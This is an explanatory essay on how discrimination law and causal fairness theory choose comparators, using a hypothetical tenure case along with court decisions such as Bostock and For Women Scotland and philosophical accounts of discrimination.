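Even when the same file can be put through twice, the test repeats only the decision. Jessica's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML...* quotes an example from Lily Hu about Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. If we change only his name, we compare him with a White Greg who also has 3.7. But if being Black had lowered Jamal's grades, Greg might have had 3.9 at the same school, or 3.82 at a mostly White school nearby. We can run the program on all three Gregs and get an exact answer for each,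 but we still won't know which of them Jamal would have been. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) discuss another worry, that a name is only one sign of race.

### People whom employers come to see differently

A few people appear in both of the groups being compared, because employers treat them as men for part of their careers and as women for the rest, or record them as White in one job and non-White in the next.

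In *Before and After*, Schilt and Wiswall (2008) surveyed transgender workers about their jobs before and after they transitioned. Trans women's average earnings fell by nearly a third, while trans men's rose slightly. Each worker had much the same skills and education before and after, so differences in ability are an unlikely explanation.

Comparing a person's pay before and after a gender transition applies Holland's scientific solution, using an earlier observation of the person in place of the missing one. It assumes that, without transitioning, the person would have earned the same in the later year as in the earlier one. It also assumes that transitioning affects pay only by changing the sex that employers see, which is doubtful, because an employer may penalise someone for having transitioned.

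Let $g$ be the cost of being seen as a woman rather than a man, and $s$ the cost of being known to have transitioned. Trans women lose $g + s$, and trans men gain $g - s$. Suppose the loss is 32 per cent and the gain 2 per cent, which roughly fits the survey. If $s$ is the same for both groups, then $g$ is 17 and $s$ is 15. But if $s$ is 25 for trans women and only 5 for trans men, the same loss and gain imply that $g$ is 7. The size of the result is much less certain than its direction, which seems fairly safe because $g$ would reach zero only if the penalty for transitioning were more than 30 points larger for trans women than for trans men.

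Selection can distort the figures in either direction. Suppose ten trans women each earned 40,000 before transitioning, and afterward five lose their jobs and five keep the same pay. If a survey compares only people who are working at both times, it will show no loss. But some people may wait to transition until their career is already going badly and they have less to lose, in which case part of the fall in earnings would have happened anyway.

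Transitioning doesn't change a person's earlier life either. A scientist who published 18 papers while colleagues took her for a man still has those papers afterwards. We can learn from her later treatment how a university treats a woman with 18 papers, but not how many she would have written if everyone had treated her as a woman from the start, which is the number Clara's case depends on.

For race, the closest evidence comes from Brazil, where employers report their workers' race to the government and different employers often classify the same person differently. Cornwell, Rivera and Schmutte (2017), in *Wage Discrimination When Identity Is Subjective*, followed workers from job to job. Those whose recorded race changed from non-White to White got a pay rise, and those whose record changed the other way took a pay cut of similar size. As much as 40 per cent of the racial wage gap remained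 after the researchers controlled for everything about a worker that stays the same between jobs.

These workers changed employers when their recorded race changed, so the comparison assumes that nothing else about the move is linked to both recorded race and pay. A worker who has just learned a valuable skill may dress differently, get a better job and look Whiter to the new employer. Pay could even influence the record, if a personnel clerk is more likely to record a well-paid manager as White than a cleaner with the same skin colour. Promotion would then come with a change to White and demotion with a change to non-White, the same symmetrical pattern that wage discrimination would produce. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how the new employer saw the worker's race before the job and wage were settled.

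## How do courts use comparators, and what happens when there is none?

Employers rarely admit that race or sex influenced a decision, so judges have to infer the reason from how the employer behaved. The usual evidence is a comparator. If the university denied Clara tenure but granted it to a man in the same position, her sex becomes a plausible explanation, and the university has to offer another one.

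### What a comparator does for a claim

American courts use an order of proof that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* in 1973:

1. The complainant makes a *prima facie* case, meaning enough initial evidence to create a presumption of discrimination. She usually shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, suffered an adverse decision, and fared worse than "similarly situated" people outside the group.
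2. The employer puts forward a lawful reason.
3. The complainant tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

The comparator is part of the first step. If the employer then does not respond, the complainant wins. To prevent this, the employer only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason, and does not have to persuade the court that it was the real one. The presumption then disappears, and the complainant has to prove her case like any other plaintiff.

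European law shifts more of the burden of proof to the employer than American law does. Under the EU's equality directives and section 136 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, once a complainant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the employer loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. A British employer therefore loses if the evidence on that question is evenly balanced, whereas an American employer would win.

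### Clara's two possible claims

These rules mainly apply to claims of *direct discrimination* (*disparate treatment* in the US), in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. In *indirect discrimination* (*disparate impact*), the employer applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule disadvantages one group and the employer can't justify it. A complainant doesn't have to prove a discriminatory motive to claim indirect discrimination.

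Mike is Clara's comparator for a direct claim, and the claim fails because the university also refused him with the same 12 papers. Vincent doesn't qualify as a comparator because he has six more papers, and the university counts papers. To argue that she has six fewer papers because of motherhood, Clara would have to challenge the tenure rule itself, using figures for women and men as groups. Even if she were right about the six papers, she could still lose, because the university could defend the rule as a business necessity in the US or as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim in Britain.

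In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion test that ethnic-minority candidates passed at about 40 per cent of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The judges held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap, but that the employer could defeat an individual's claim by showing that the person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. Zatz (2016) proposes a similar reading of American law, in which group statistics are evidence that some individuals lost out because of their race or sex.

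### How similar is similar enough?

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, tried to settle the American test for direct claims in *Lewis v. City of Union City, Georgia* (Newsom, 2019). Jacqueline Lewis was a Black police detective who had survived a heart attack. When her chief began requiring officers to take a five-second Taser shock in training, her doctor advised against it. The chief put her on unpaid leave, and the city dismissed her a few weeks later, when her paid leave had run out and she hadn't completed the paperwork for more leave. She pointed to two white male officers who had failed fitness tests. The city gave each of them 90 days to correct the problem, and one was on unpaid leave for 449 days before the city dismissed him.

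Earlier decisions had sometimes demanded a "nearly identical" comparator. Lewis proposed allowing any comparison that wasn't useless. Judge Newsom, writing for the majority, thought the first test too strict and the second too lax. The majority required comparators who are "similarly situated in all material respects". Ordinarily, a comparator will have done much the same thing as the plaintiff, under the same rule and the same supervisor, and will have a similar work history. Their job titles needn't match, and a woman dismissed for arriving an hour late could compare herself to a man who habitually leaves an hour early. The two men Lewis chose as comparators didn't qualify, because their cases arose years later, under different policies and for different conditions. Later in 2019, a smaller panel of the same court still let her claim continue on the evidence as a whole.

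In *Ismael v. Roundtree* (Tjoflat, 2025), a sheriff's office fired a deputy eight days after he complained of racial harassment, saying he had used his patrol car for personal trips. Former colleagues testified that they often did the same without being punished. The trial judge rejected this evidence because the colleagues were not proper comparators, and the appeals court reversed. A complainant who can't make a prima facie case loses only the presumption of an unlawful motive. The judge must still ask whether a jury could infer such a motive from the whole record, including imperfect comparators.

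In *Johnson v. Miami-Dade County* (Tjoflat, 2026), Harrius Johnson, a Black police officer, named ten comparators, none of whom met the *Lewis* test. Five had clean records, and none had more than three disciplinary entries, while Johnson had five. The court accepted that the comparators still counted as evidence, but Johnson had nothing else to support his discrimination claim, and they were not enough for him to win.

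Other American courts are stricter at the first step. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a Mexican American teacher's claim because he had no better-treated comparator "under nearly identical circumstances", as HR Dive reported. He had argued that the Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), which barred courts from requiring extra evidence from members of majority groups. The Fifth Circuit disagreed. Pospis Law's *Fifth Circuit Finds That SCOTUS Ames Decision Did Not Alter Rule* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the comparison "cannot be too rigid", which is hard to reconcile with requiring "nearly identical" circumstances.

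The Supreme Court has not resolved these differences. It refused to reconsider the 1973 framework in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026). It refused again that autumn, in the case that Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* describes.

### Comparators who never existed

British and EU law allow a complainant to rely on a *hypothetical comparator* instead of a real person. Section 13 of the Equality Act covers treatment less favourable than the employer "treats or would treat others", and the word "would" allows the hypothetical comparison. The EU directive on sex equality has similar wording. Under section 23 of the Act, there must be no material difference between the complainant's case and the comparator's.

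The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003). Shamoon and two men, all police chief inspectors, carried out staff appraisals. Personnel Today's *Lords set the standard for sex discrimination claims* (2003) reports that staff complained about Shamoon's appraisals and that her superior then stopped her from doing them. Nobody had complained about the men, so the Lords held that they were not valid comparators and that she should be compared with a hypothetical male chief inspector who had attracted the same complaints. She lost because she had no adequate evidence that he would have kept the task. Thompsons' *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary*, a note by a trade-union law firm, concludes that the decision gives complainants less freedom to choose their comparators.

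A complainant who relies on a hypothetical comparator does not have to find a man in her exact position, but she still needs evidence of how her employer would have treated such a man. Lord Nicholls suggested that tribunals could often avoid "arid and confusing disputes" about the comparator by first asking why the employer acted as it did.

The hypothetical comparator in British law doesn't help Clara either. In a direct discrimination claim, hers would be a man with 12 papers, like Mike. She couldn't use a man like Vincent, because a different paper count would be a material difference.

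### Which woman should a gay man be compared with?

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide what counts as a material difference. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids dismissing an individual "because of" sex but doesn't mention sexual orientation. A Georgia county had dismissed its employee Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. Gorsuch (2020), writing for six of the nine justices, read "because of" as calling for a test in which we change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. He assumed for the sake of argument that sex meant biological sex.

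Suppose an employer dismisses everyone who is gay and keeps everyone else.

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | dismissed | kept |
| Woman | kept | dismissed |

The Supreme Court majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. In the passage that Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Title VII Bars Discrimination Based on Sexual Orientation* (2020) quotes, the two are "materially identical in all respects" apart from their sex. The employer fires the man and keeps the woman, so it fires him because of his sex.

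Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that the two employees also differ in sexual orientation. If we hold orientation constant, the man's comparator is a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also dismiss. He pointed out that the dismissed man and woman differ in their own sex and in the sex they are attracted to, but both are gay.

Changing one thing at a time can't settle which comparator to use for a gay man, because changing his sex also changes either his sexual orientation or the sex he is attracted to. In a structural causal model, the dispute is over which trait to treat as the background variable. If it is attraction to men, changing his sex produces a straight woman, but if it is attraction to one's own sex, the same intervention produces a lesbian.

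The majority therefore needed a further argument, which it based on the word "individual". OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County* explains that the justices understood discrimination as different treatment of one employee, not of a class. An employer who dismisses both gay men and lesbians may treat the sexes equally as groups, but the majority held that he takes sex into account in each dismissal. Alito replied that an employer could refuse all gay applicants without learning their sex. The majority answered that nobody can say whether an applicant is gay without referring to the applicant's sex.

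A parallel case supports the majority. An employer who dismisses anyone married to a person of another race treats all races alike, and if we hold "being in a mixed marriage" constant, no employee's race affects whether they are dismissed. But American courts call this race discrimination. Alito accepted that result and explained it by the history of racial subordination. That may be a good reason, but it means his choice of comparator can't settle such cases by itself.

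The same dispute arose again in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), where the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on certain hormone treatments for transgender minors. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a transgender boy who was refused testosterone for gender dysphoria would still be refused it if his biological sex were male, because he would have none of the diagnoses for which the state allows it. That comparison holds the medical purpose fixed. The dissenting justices described the purpose as developing a male body. The law allows doctors to help some boys do this, so on that description the refusal does depend on the patient's sex.

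### For Women Scotland

In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court held in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, even for someone with a certificate recognising a different gender. Gorsuch had used this meaning of "sex" only as a working assumption.

This affects who can serve as a comparator. In a claim based on her own sex, a trans woman now counts as a man, so her comparator is a woman. The judges noted that she can also claim if an employer treats her worse because he thinks she is a woman. It follows that her comparator is then someone he doesn't think is a woman. If he treats her worse for being trans, the claim is based on gender reassignment, which the Act protects separately, and her comparator is someone who isn't trans. The same employee may therefore need three different comparators, depending on her employer's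 reason.

American law treats firing someone for being transgender as sex discrimination. Aimee Stephens lost her job at a funeral home after announcing that she would live as a woman. The *Bostock* majority compared an employee like her, identified as male at birth, with one who was identified as female at birth and also lived as a woman.

### Pregnancy

The British judges relied partly on the Act's pregnancy rules, which protect "women" and would exclude a pregnant trans man if his certificate made him legally male. Pregnancy had made comparators difficult to use long before that ruling.

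In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld a California disability insurance scheme that excluded normal pregnancy. The majority divided people into pregnant women and non-pregnant persons, and found no sex discrimination because the second group includes both sexes. Two years later, in *General Electric v. Gilbert*, the court applied the same reasoning under Title VII to a company's plan.

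Congress overturned *Gilbert* in 1978 by defining sex discrimination to include pregnancy. It also supplied a comparator by requiring employers to treat pregnant workers like others who are "similar in their ability or inability to work". A pregnant driver who can't lift heavy parcels can therefore compare her treatment with that of an injured driver who can't lift them either. *Parity by Comparison* (Simon, 2015) argues that this comparison became more valuable once Congress required employers to accommodate temporary disabilities. Since 2023, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act has required employers to provide reasonable accommodation for pregnancy, whether or not there is a comparator.

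The European Court of Justice dispensed with the comparator much earlier. A Dutch training centre had refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker, its selection committee's preferred candidate, because she was pregnant and its insurer wouldn't cover her leave. All the candidates were women, but in *Dekker* (1990) the court held that this didn't matter, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. As an intervention, this amounts to changing Dekker's sex and everything that follows from it, so a male Dekker would not have been pregnant and would have got the job. The *Gilbert* majority in effect held pregnancy fixed, so no man could serve as a comparator. Britain later wrote the European approach into section 18 of the Equality Act, which prohibits treating a woman "unfavourably" because of pregnancy instead of "less favourably" than someone else.

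Comparison can still help when there is no direct comparator. Waldman (2021), in *Compared to What*, gives the example of places that tax tampons and pads but exempt bandages and adult diapers. Although no man needs the taxed products, the contrast with the exempt ones makes the unfairness obvious.

### Two attributes at once

Five Black women sued General Motors after it laid off workers by seniority. The company had hired no Black women at their plant before 1964, so they had little seniority and lost their jobs. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal trial judge dismissed their sex claim because the company had hired white women during that time. He told them to pursue race discrimination in a separate lawsuit and refused to let them combine the race and sex claims.

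Comparing one person at a time shows what went wrong. Here are two employers with different rules.

| Applicant | First employer refuses only Black women | Second employer hires only white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | refused | refused |
| White woman | hired | refused |
| Black man | hired | refused |
| White man | hired | hired |

A Black woman whom the first employer refused would have got the job if she had been either white or a man. She should win on both grounds, and the white women on the payroll are evidence for her race claim. The judge counted them against her sex claim because he compared women with men as groups.

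The second employer is more openly discriminatory, but changing only the complainant's race or only her sex doesn't show it, because he would also have refused a white woman or a Black man. The discrimination appears only when she is compared with a white man, who differs from her in both race and sex. American law can deal with this employer because, since 1991, Title VII has also covered decisions in which race or sex was a "motivating factor", even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

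In *Comparison in intersectional discrimination*, Atrey finds two difficulties in British and American cases. Some courts accept only white men as comparators, while others must choose among white women, Black men and several other groups with no clear reason to prefer one.

Courts and legislators have differed on whether a discrimination claim can combine grounds such as race and sex. In 1980 the Fifth Circuit accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women well. The British Parliament allowed claims on two combined grounds in section 14 of the Equality Act, but successive governments did not bring the section into force. The EU's top court refused in 2016 to recognise a combined claim where neither ground succeeded alone. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency does recognise combinations of sex with other grounds and, when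 no real comparator exists, allows evidence of how an employer would have paid a hypothetical one.

Clara's complaint also combines being a woman with being a parent, which Americans call a *sex-plus* claim. McAllister argues that such a complainant can win without a comparator, but that if she relies on one, it must be someone of the opposite sex. Clara's comparator would therefore have to be a father, because comparing her with a childless woman who has tenure would show at most that the university penalises parents.

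### Do comparators screen out valid claims?

Goldberg (2011), in *Discrimination by Comparison*, argues that judges have turned comparators from a useful way of detecting discrimination into part of its definition. A complainant could usually find a comparator in a factory where dozens of people did the same job, but a senior manager or a specialist may have none. One trial court rejected all 24 comparators that a complainant proposed. Goldberg also points to cases where the Supreme Court found discrimination, or accepted that it was possible, without a comparator. One of them involved harassment in an all-male workplace. According to the Yale Law Journal, a federal judge later cited her article when discussing the difficulties that senior managers face.

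Her article reports that employees who win discrimination trials lose 42 per cent of the resulting appeals, while employers who win lose fewer than 8 per cent. These figures cover all kinds of discrimination cases. They don't show how many people lost because they had no comparator, or how many of those had a good case.

The defence of comparators is that courts cannot test a claim without them. Newsom argued in *Lewis* that discrimination means treating like cases differently. Every qualified minority employee who loses a job meets the other three conditions of a prima facie case, even one dismissed for constant lateness. If those three were enough, employers would have to disprove discrimination whenever they dismissed such an employee. *The Phoenix from the Ash* (Sullivan, 2009) also favours comparators, but because pointing to a better-treated colleague is simpler and more direct than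 the formal stages of proof American courts have developed.

Newsom is right that a claim needs some comparison, but his argument doesn't establish that the comparator has to be a colleague. In one of Goldberg's examples, *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm denied Ann Hopkins a partnership, and the trial court found no comparable man who had fared better. But partners had criticised her as too aggressive, and one had advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The question was still whether the firm would have promoted a man who behaved as she did, and the partners' remarks were better evidence of that than most colleagues' files would have been.

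## When does a difference between the two outcomes count as unfair?

Suppose the university refused Clara tenure, and we somehow know that it would have granted her tenure as a man. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, this difference is enough to make the rule unfair to her. But some such differences seem harmless, and some decisions seem unfair even though the person would have received the same decision in either group.

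### A difference that seems fair

In *Just Machines*, Castro describes an internship that requires fluent Spanish. One applicant, whom Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023) call Simon in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, fails the language test because he isn't Hispanic and never studied Spanish. Had he been Hispanic, he would have passed without taking a class, presumably because he would have spoken Spanish at home. The test therefore violates counterfactual fairness, but Castro thinks it is fair.

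Castro's example is convincing because the job requires Spanish, the test passes all the fluent applicants and nobody else, and everybody had the opportunity to study the language. If Simon's school had offered Spanish only to Hispanic pupils, he would have a grievance, though perhaps against the school rather than the company. Even in the original version, he would have had to learn in class what Hispanic applicants picked up at home. Someone who thinks that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose could still call the result unfair.

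Clara's result is harder to excuse than Simon's, although both rules fail the same test. Her university could argue that research needs papers just as the internship needs Spanish, but Simon could have taken a Spanish class. In the model, Clara could have avoided losing six papers only by not having a child, while a man could have had the child and kept the papers.

### Letting some effects stand

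Kusner and colleagues had already proposed a way to allow for harmless differences, in the supplement to their paper. It uses *paths*, which are chains of arrows in the causal graph that lead from the protected attribute to the decision. The modeller decides which paths are unfair. Let $F$ stand for the features that lie on no unfair path, and $f$ for the person's recorded values of them. A rule satisfies *path-dependent counterfactual fairness* if

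$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a,\, F \leftarrow f}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a',\, F \leftarrow f}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x).$$

The only change from the original definition is that both sides keep $F$ at its recorded values.

Kusner and colleagues apply this to admissions at Berkeley, where women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. In their simplest version, sex affects admission only through the choice of department. Suppose Joan applied to history, which admits 20 per cent of applicants, but would have applied to physics, which admits 60 per cent, if she had been a man.

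| | Joan's chance as a woman | Joan's chance as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Her department can change | 20% | 60% |
| Her department stays history | 20% | 20% |
| Her department stays history, but history favours men | 20% | 30% |

Under the original definition, the process is unfair because 20 per cent differs from 60, even though neither department considers sex. Under the path-dependent version, Joan's choice of history is acceptable, so there is no difference. The process would still be unfair under this version if the history department favoured men, as in the last row.

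Bhadane and colleagues show that, if there are no hidden common causes, testing the path-dependent version on the Berkeley data means checking whether admission is unrelated to sex within each department. Statisticians had already run this check in 1975. One of their critics, William Kruskal, objected that it can mislead if a hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose only the best-qualified women apply to history, while men apply whatever their qualifications. Equal admission rates would then suggest that the department holds women to a higher standard.

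People who agree on every arrow in a causal graph can still disagree about which paths are fair. Kusner and colleagues accept the effect of sex on choice of department because they think applicants control that choice, whatever cultural conditions influence it. They also suggest that sex might not count as a protected attribute in this case. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) likewise assumes that applicants chose freely. According to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), Chiappa and Isaac also labelled the path through department fair and the direct path unfair.

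Nothing in the graph supports these labels. Someone who believes that schools steer girls away from physics would draw the same arrow from sex to department and call it unfair. Free choice also doesn't fully answer Joan's complaint. It explains why she applied to history, but the university decided how many places history would have.

The labels become harder to apply when the same feature lies on both a fair path and an unfair one. Suppose Joan prefers history, but her school kept girls out of advanced mathematics, which physics requires. If we call the school's policy unfair, her choice of department lies on an unfair path, so Kusner and colleagues' definition no longer holds it fixed. The definition then counts the whole effect of sex on that choice as unfair, including the part that comes from her own preference.

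*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a more precise method that considers each causal path separately. We would give Joan the mathematics she would have taken as a boy, keep her actual preferences, and work out where she would have applied. If she would still have chosen history, the school's policy made no difference to her admission. This method answers her complaint better, but we would need to know how much of her choice came from the school and how much from her.

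### Can a decision be unfair without a difference?

Castro also describes a program, SUNDIAL, that satisfies counterfactual fairness but produces results Castro considers unfair. SUNDIAL labels defendants high risk if they are mischievous and know the law, and race affects neither trait. But police watch some schools and not others, so no white person who knows the law ever comes before the program. As a result, SUNDIAL labels innocent Black people high risk more often than innocent white people.

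Loi and colleagues agree that a decision can be unfair without such a difference, but argue that it cannot then be discrimination. They propose a necessary condition for discrimination and call any outcome that meets it *K-discrimination*. The condition is that the person's chance of the same treatment would be different in a nearby world where they belonged to another socially salient group. A group is socially salient if perceived membership affects how people deal with one another in many areas of life. In a *nearby* world, society works as it actually does, and the only changes are the person's group and whatever follows from that change.

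Simon is not a counterexample, because the condition is necessary for discrimination but not sufficient. His result meets the condition, but the company may not have discriminated against him.

Two of their examples show what the condition includes and leaves out:

- In *Machinery*, a company buys machines that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. Sex affects height, so a woman of 1.68 metres might have been 1.81 metres tall as a man and kept her job. This is K-discrimination.
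- In *Aetastopia*, an imaginary country, age is the only thing that affects whether people reoffend on parole. A program grants parole by age, and it releases men and women at different rates because their ages differ. Being a woman doesn't change anyone's age, so a 25-year-old woman would have received the same decision as a man. This is not K-discrimination.

Loi and colleagues think the company in *Machinery* does something wrong, but could be justified overall if safety rules required the machines and no others were available. Comparing the woman with a man who is 1.68 metres tall would miss the problem, just as comparing Clara with Mike does. In the model, Clara's university also meets the condition, but this alone doesn't prove that it discriminated against her.

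SUNDIAL is a harder case for them because it looks like discrimination. They reply that Castro's description leaves out why the police watch some schools and not others. If the reason is racism, race affects whom the program assesses, and a Black defendant labelled high risk might never have been assessed if they had been white. If the pattern arose by chance, they deny that it is discrimination.

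This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on extending the process back from the program to the police. If we can choose where a process begins, we can find a difference in almost any case that looks like discrimination, so the condition becomes very hard to refute.

### Andrea's application

Loi and colleagues use their condition to criticise two well-known philosophical accounts of discrimination. One is by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who holds that people can suffer discrimination because others believe they belong to a group, even if they don't.

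Loi and colleagues give a counterexample in which Andrea, an Italian man, applies for a job with a sexist German employer called Hans. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's name in Germany, so Hans takes him for a woman and rejects him. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, this is discrimination. Loi and colleagues say it isn't, because Hans would also have rejected Andrea if he had been a woman. They accept that Hans wronged him by deciding on arbitrary grounds, but call it a failed attempt to discriminate.

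Lippert-Rasmussen has a good reply, which is that Hans acted on the same prejudice towards Andrea as he would towards a woman, and Andrea lost the job because of it. The only difference is that Andrea is a man, which Hans didn't know. Andrea's case also passes a slightly different counterfactual test, since he would have got the job if Hans had *believed* he was a man. Audit studies with invented résumés measure this kind of effect. British law also protects people whose employers are mistaken about their sex, as the judges in *For Women Scotland* noted.

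K-discrimination may not even exclude Andrea. Loi and colleagues consider the objection that a *woman* called Andrea would also be rejected as a man if she kept her name. They answer that she would probably have had a man's name, such as Markus, so she did lose the job because of her sex. But if names can change in the comparison, then Andrea himself might have been called Markus if he had been German, and Hans might have hired him. Nationality is plausibly a socially salient group, and a different chance in just one nearby world is enough to meet the condition. Loi and colleagues could reply that to test a claim about sex, we should change only his sex. They would then have to say which attribute is at issue before applying the condition.

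### The lottery

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives the other account. She calls a policy discriminatory if it treats people differently because of a trait or has a disparate impact on people who have it. In her view, *demeaning* someone is what makes discrimination wrong. To demean someone, an act must express that they are less worthy of concern, and whoever is responsible must have power or higher status.

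Loi and colleagues ask what this account implies about a lottery that companies use for two years to choose top managers. Each draw is between a man and a woman of equal merit. The lottery is unbiased, but men happen to win 60 per cent of the draws. In ten such draws, men would win at least six about 38 per cent of the time by luck alone.

A lottery that favours men only by chance clearly isn't wrongful discrimination, and Loi and colleagues think Hellman can explain why in only two ways. She could say that a disparity due to chance is not a disparate impact, but that relies on whether sex influenced the result. Or she could say that the lottery doesn't demean women, but a lottery rigged in favour of men would, and rigging it means letting sex influence the result. Either way, they argue, she needs a counterfactual condition.

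The argument about rigging shows that one way of letting sex influence a result is demeaning, but Loi and colleagues need to show that nothing can demean women unless sex influences a result. Hellman could point to a company that runs a fair lottery and announces that it does so because women are too emotional to be interviewed. The announcement demeans women, even though each candidate still has an equal chance.

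### Wrongs that need no comparison

Hellman (2016) develops the distinction behind this reply in *Two Concepts of Discrimination*. On a *comparative* view, a law or policy discriminates when it fails to treat people as equals; on a *noncomparative* view, it does so when it fails to treat an individual as she is entitled to be treated, regardless of how others are treated. Simons (2016) defended the comparative view against her in *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice*. Hellman answered in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* that his main criticism rested on a confusion and that American equal protection law reflects both concepts.

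Suppose motherhood didn't reduce the number of papers Clara published, so the university would have denied her tenure even if she had been a man. But a member of the tenure committee wrote in her file that mothers can't be serious researchers. The remark didn't change the decision, so comparing the two outcomes would reveal nothing wrong. On a noncomparative view, the committee may still have wronged her, because it owed her an assessment free of contempt.

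A defender of the comparative view can say that the remark is part of how the committee treated Clara, and that nobody would have written it about Mike. This reply works in Clara's case, but less well if the committee insults everyone. A committee that also writes that fathers are useless parents shows contempt for both sexes, which hardly improves its treatment of Clara.

The two views also imply different remedies. In the earlier case where Clara would have got tenure as a man, the university could remove the difference by refusing tenure to everybody. That would end a purely comparative complaint, although Clara would be no better off. If she was entitled to tenure, her noncomparative complaint would remain.

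But the noncomparative view needs an account of what Clara is entitled to. If she is entitled only to a correct count of her papers, the university has given her that. If she is entitled to an assessment of her ability that allows for unequal burdens, the rule wrongs her, and it may also wrong a man who published less because he was ill. Giving up the comparison doesn't avoid the dispute over what the university should have counted.

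### What makes two cases alike

Anyone who wants to compare Clara with a man faces the same dispute. The usual principle is to treat like cases alike, but as Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), any rule for deciding which people are alike already determines how we should treat them.

If the rule is "give tenure to anyone with 15 papers", Clara and Mike are alike, and the university should refuse both. If the rule is "give tenure to anyone who would have had 15 papers without the motherhood penalty", Clara and Vincent are alike, and both should get tenure. In each case the rule determines the result, and "treat like cases alike" adds nothing.

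Peters (1997) agrees that the traditional principle is a tautology, but identifies another principle of equality that isn't. Such a principle might matter if the university had once given tenure by mistake to a man with 12 papers. The 15-paper rule gives Clara no claim to tenure, so if his good luck is still a reason to treat her the same way, that reason comes from equality rather than the rule. Most people probably find this somewhat appealing, but it doesn't help choose between Mike and Vincent, since neither benefited from a mistake.

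A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World similarly describes causal theories of discrimination as competing proposals about who counts as a person's counterpart. Choosing between them requires a moral judgement. *Proceed with Caution* says people should make that judgement by deliberating, and by gathering more information where they are unsure, instead of simply accepting an algorithm's output.

### Mike or Vincent

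Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, connect this judgement to how we see the existing state of society. They divide fairness measures into *bias preserving* and *bias transforming* ones. Alvarez and Ruggieri explain that the first kind assumes the status quo is neutral and the second doesn't. Comparing Clara with Mike takes their present records as a neutral starting point, while comparing her with Vincent allows for how her record came about.

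Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures because they think EU law aims at *substantive equality*, which requires adjusting for the lasting effects of past disadvantage. *Formal equality* only requires treating everybody the same from now on. They quote a 1965 speech in which President Lyndon Johnson said it isn't fair to free a person who has been in chains for years, bring him to the starting line of a race and tell him to compete. They distinguish substantive equality of opportunity from adjusting the results. The police in Northern Ireland adjusted the results when they recruited equal numbers of Catholics and Protestants. For Clara's university, equal opportunity would mean changing what it counts, while adjusting the results might mean reserving posts for mothers.

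*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* also proposes presuming that certain groups face inequality unless somebody disproves it. Clara would then not have to prove that she lost papers, which she probably couldn't do. But mothers who lost nothing would also get credit, just as Binns's SAT adjustment helps some applicants who suffered no adversity.

The strongest reason to choose Mike is that the university values research, and 12 papers contain the same amount of research whoever wrote them. Clara might have written six more, but nobody can read or build on papers that don't exist. Comparing her with Mike also lets the university apply its rule without guessing. If it credited Clara with papers she never wrote, it would have to defend the number to a childless colleague with 14, who might lose a post as a result. And if it corrected for motherhood, it would need either a reason not to correct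 for illness, poverty or a bad supervisor, or an estimate of how much each had held someone back.

Vincent is the better comparator if tenure is meant to reward ability. On the model's assumptions, Clara wrote 12 papers under a burden that would have reduced Vincent's 18 to 12, so her record shows as much ability as his. His record isn't neutral either. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that mothers tend to do more of the work at home, and some fathers may have time to write because their partners do it. Clara's choice to have a child doesn't justify the penalty in the way that Joan's choice might justify her lower chance of admission, because Vincent, if he is a father, made the same choice and lost no papers.

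A university might instead grant tenure according to how much it expects a researcher to publish in future. That could favour Mike's comparison, because a mother who still does most of the childcare may continue to publish less. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) proposes testing whether the value of an algorithm's output as evidence depends on structural injustice. Clara's paper count could fail such a test, because it may predict fewer future papers only because an unfair division of childcare will continue. Refusing her tenure for that reason would disadvantage her a second time for the same unfairness.

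Mike is the right comparator for judging the committee, since the question is whether it applied the university's rule evenly. Vincent is more relevant for judging the rule itself if the penalty is real, because the comparison with Mike assumes that papers are the right thing to count. The objection about illness and poverty still has force, but it supports correcting for more burdens where the university can measure them. For example, the university could allow for time spent caring for children, whoever did the caring. This would also help a father who stayed at home, whereas a correction based on sex would leave him with the same 12 papers as Mike.

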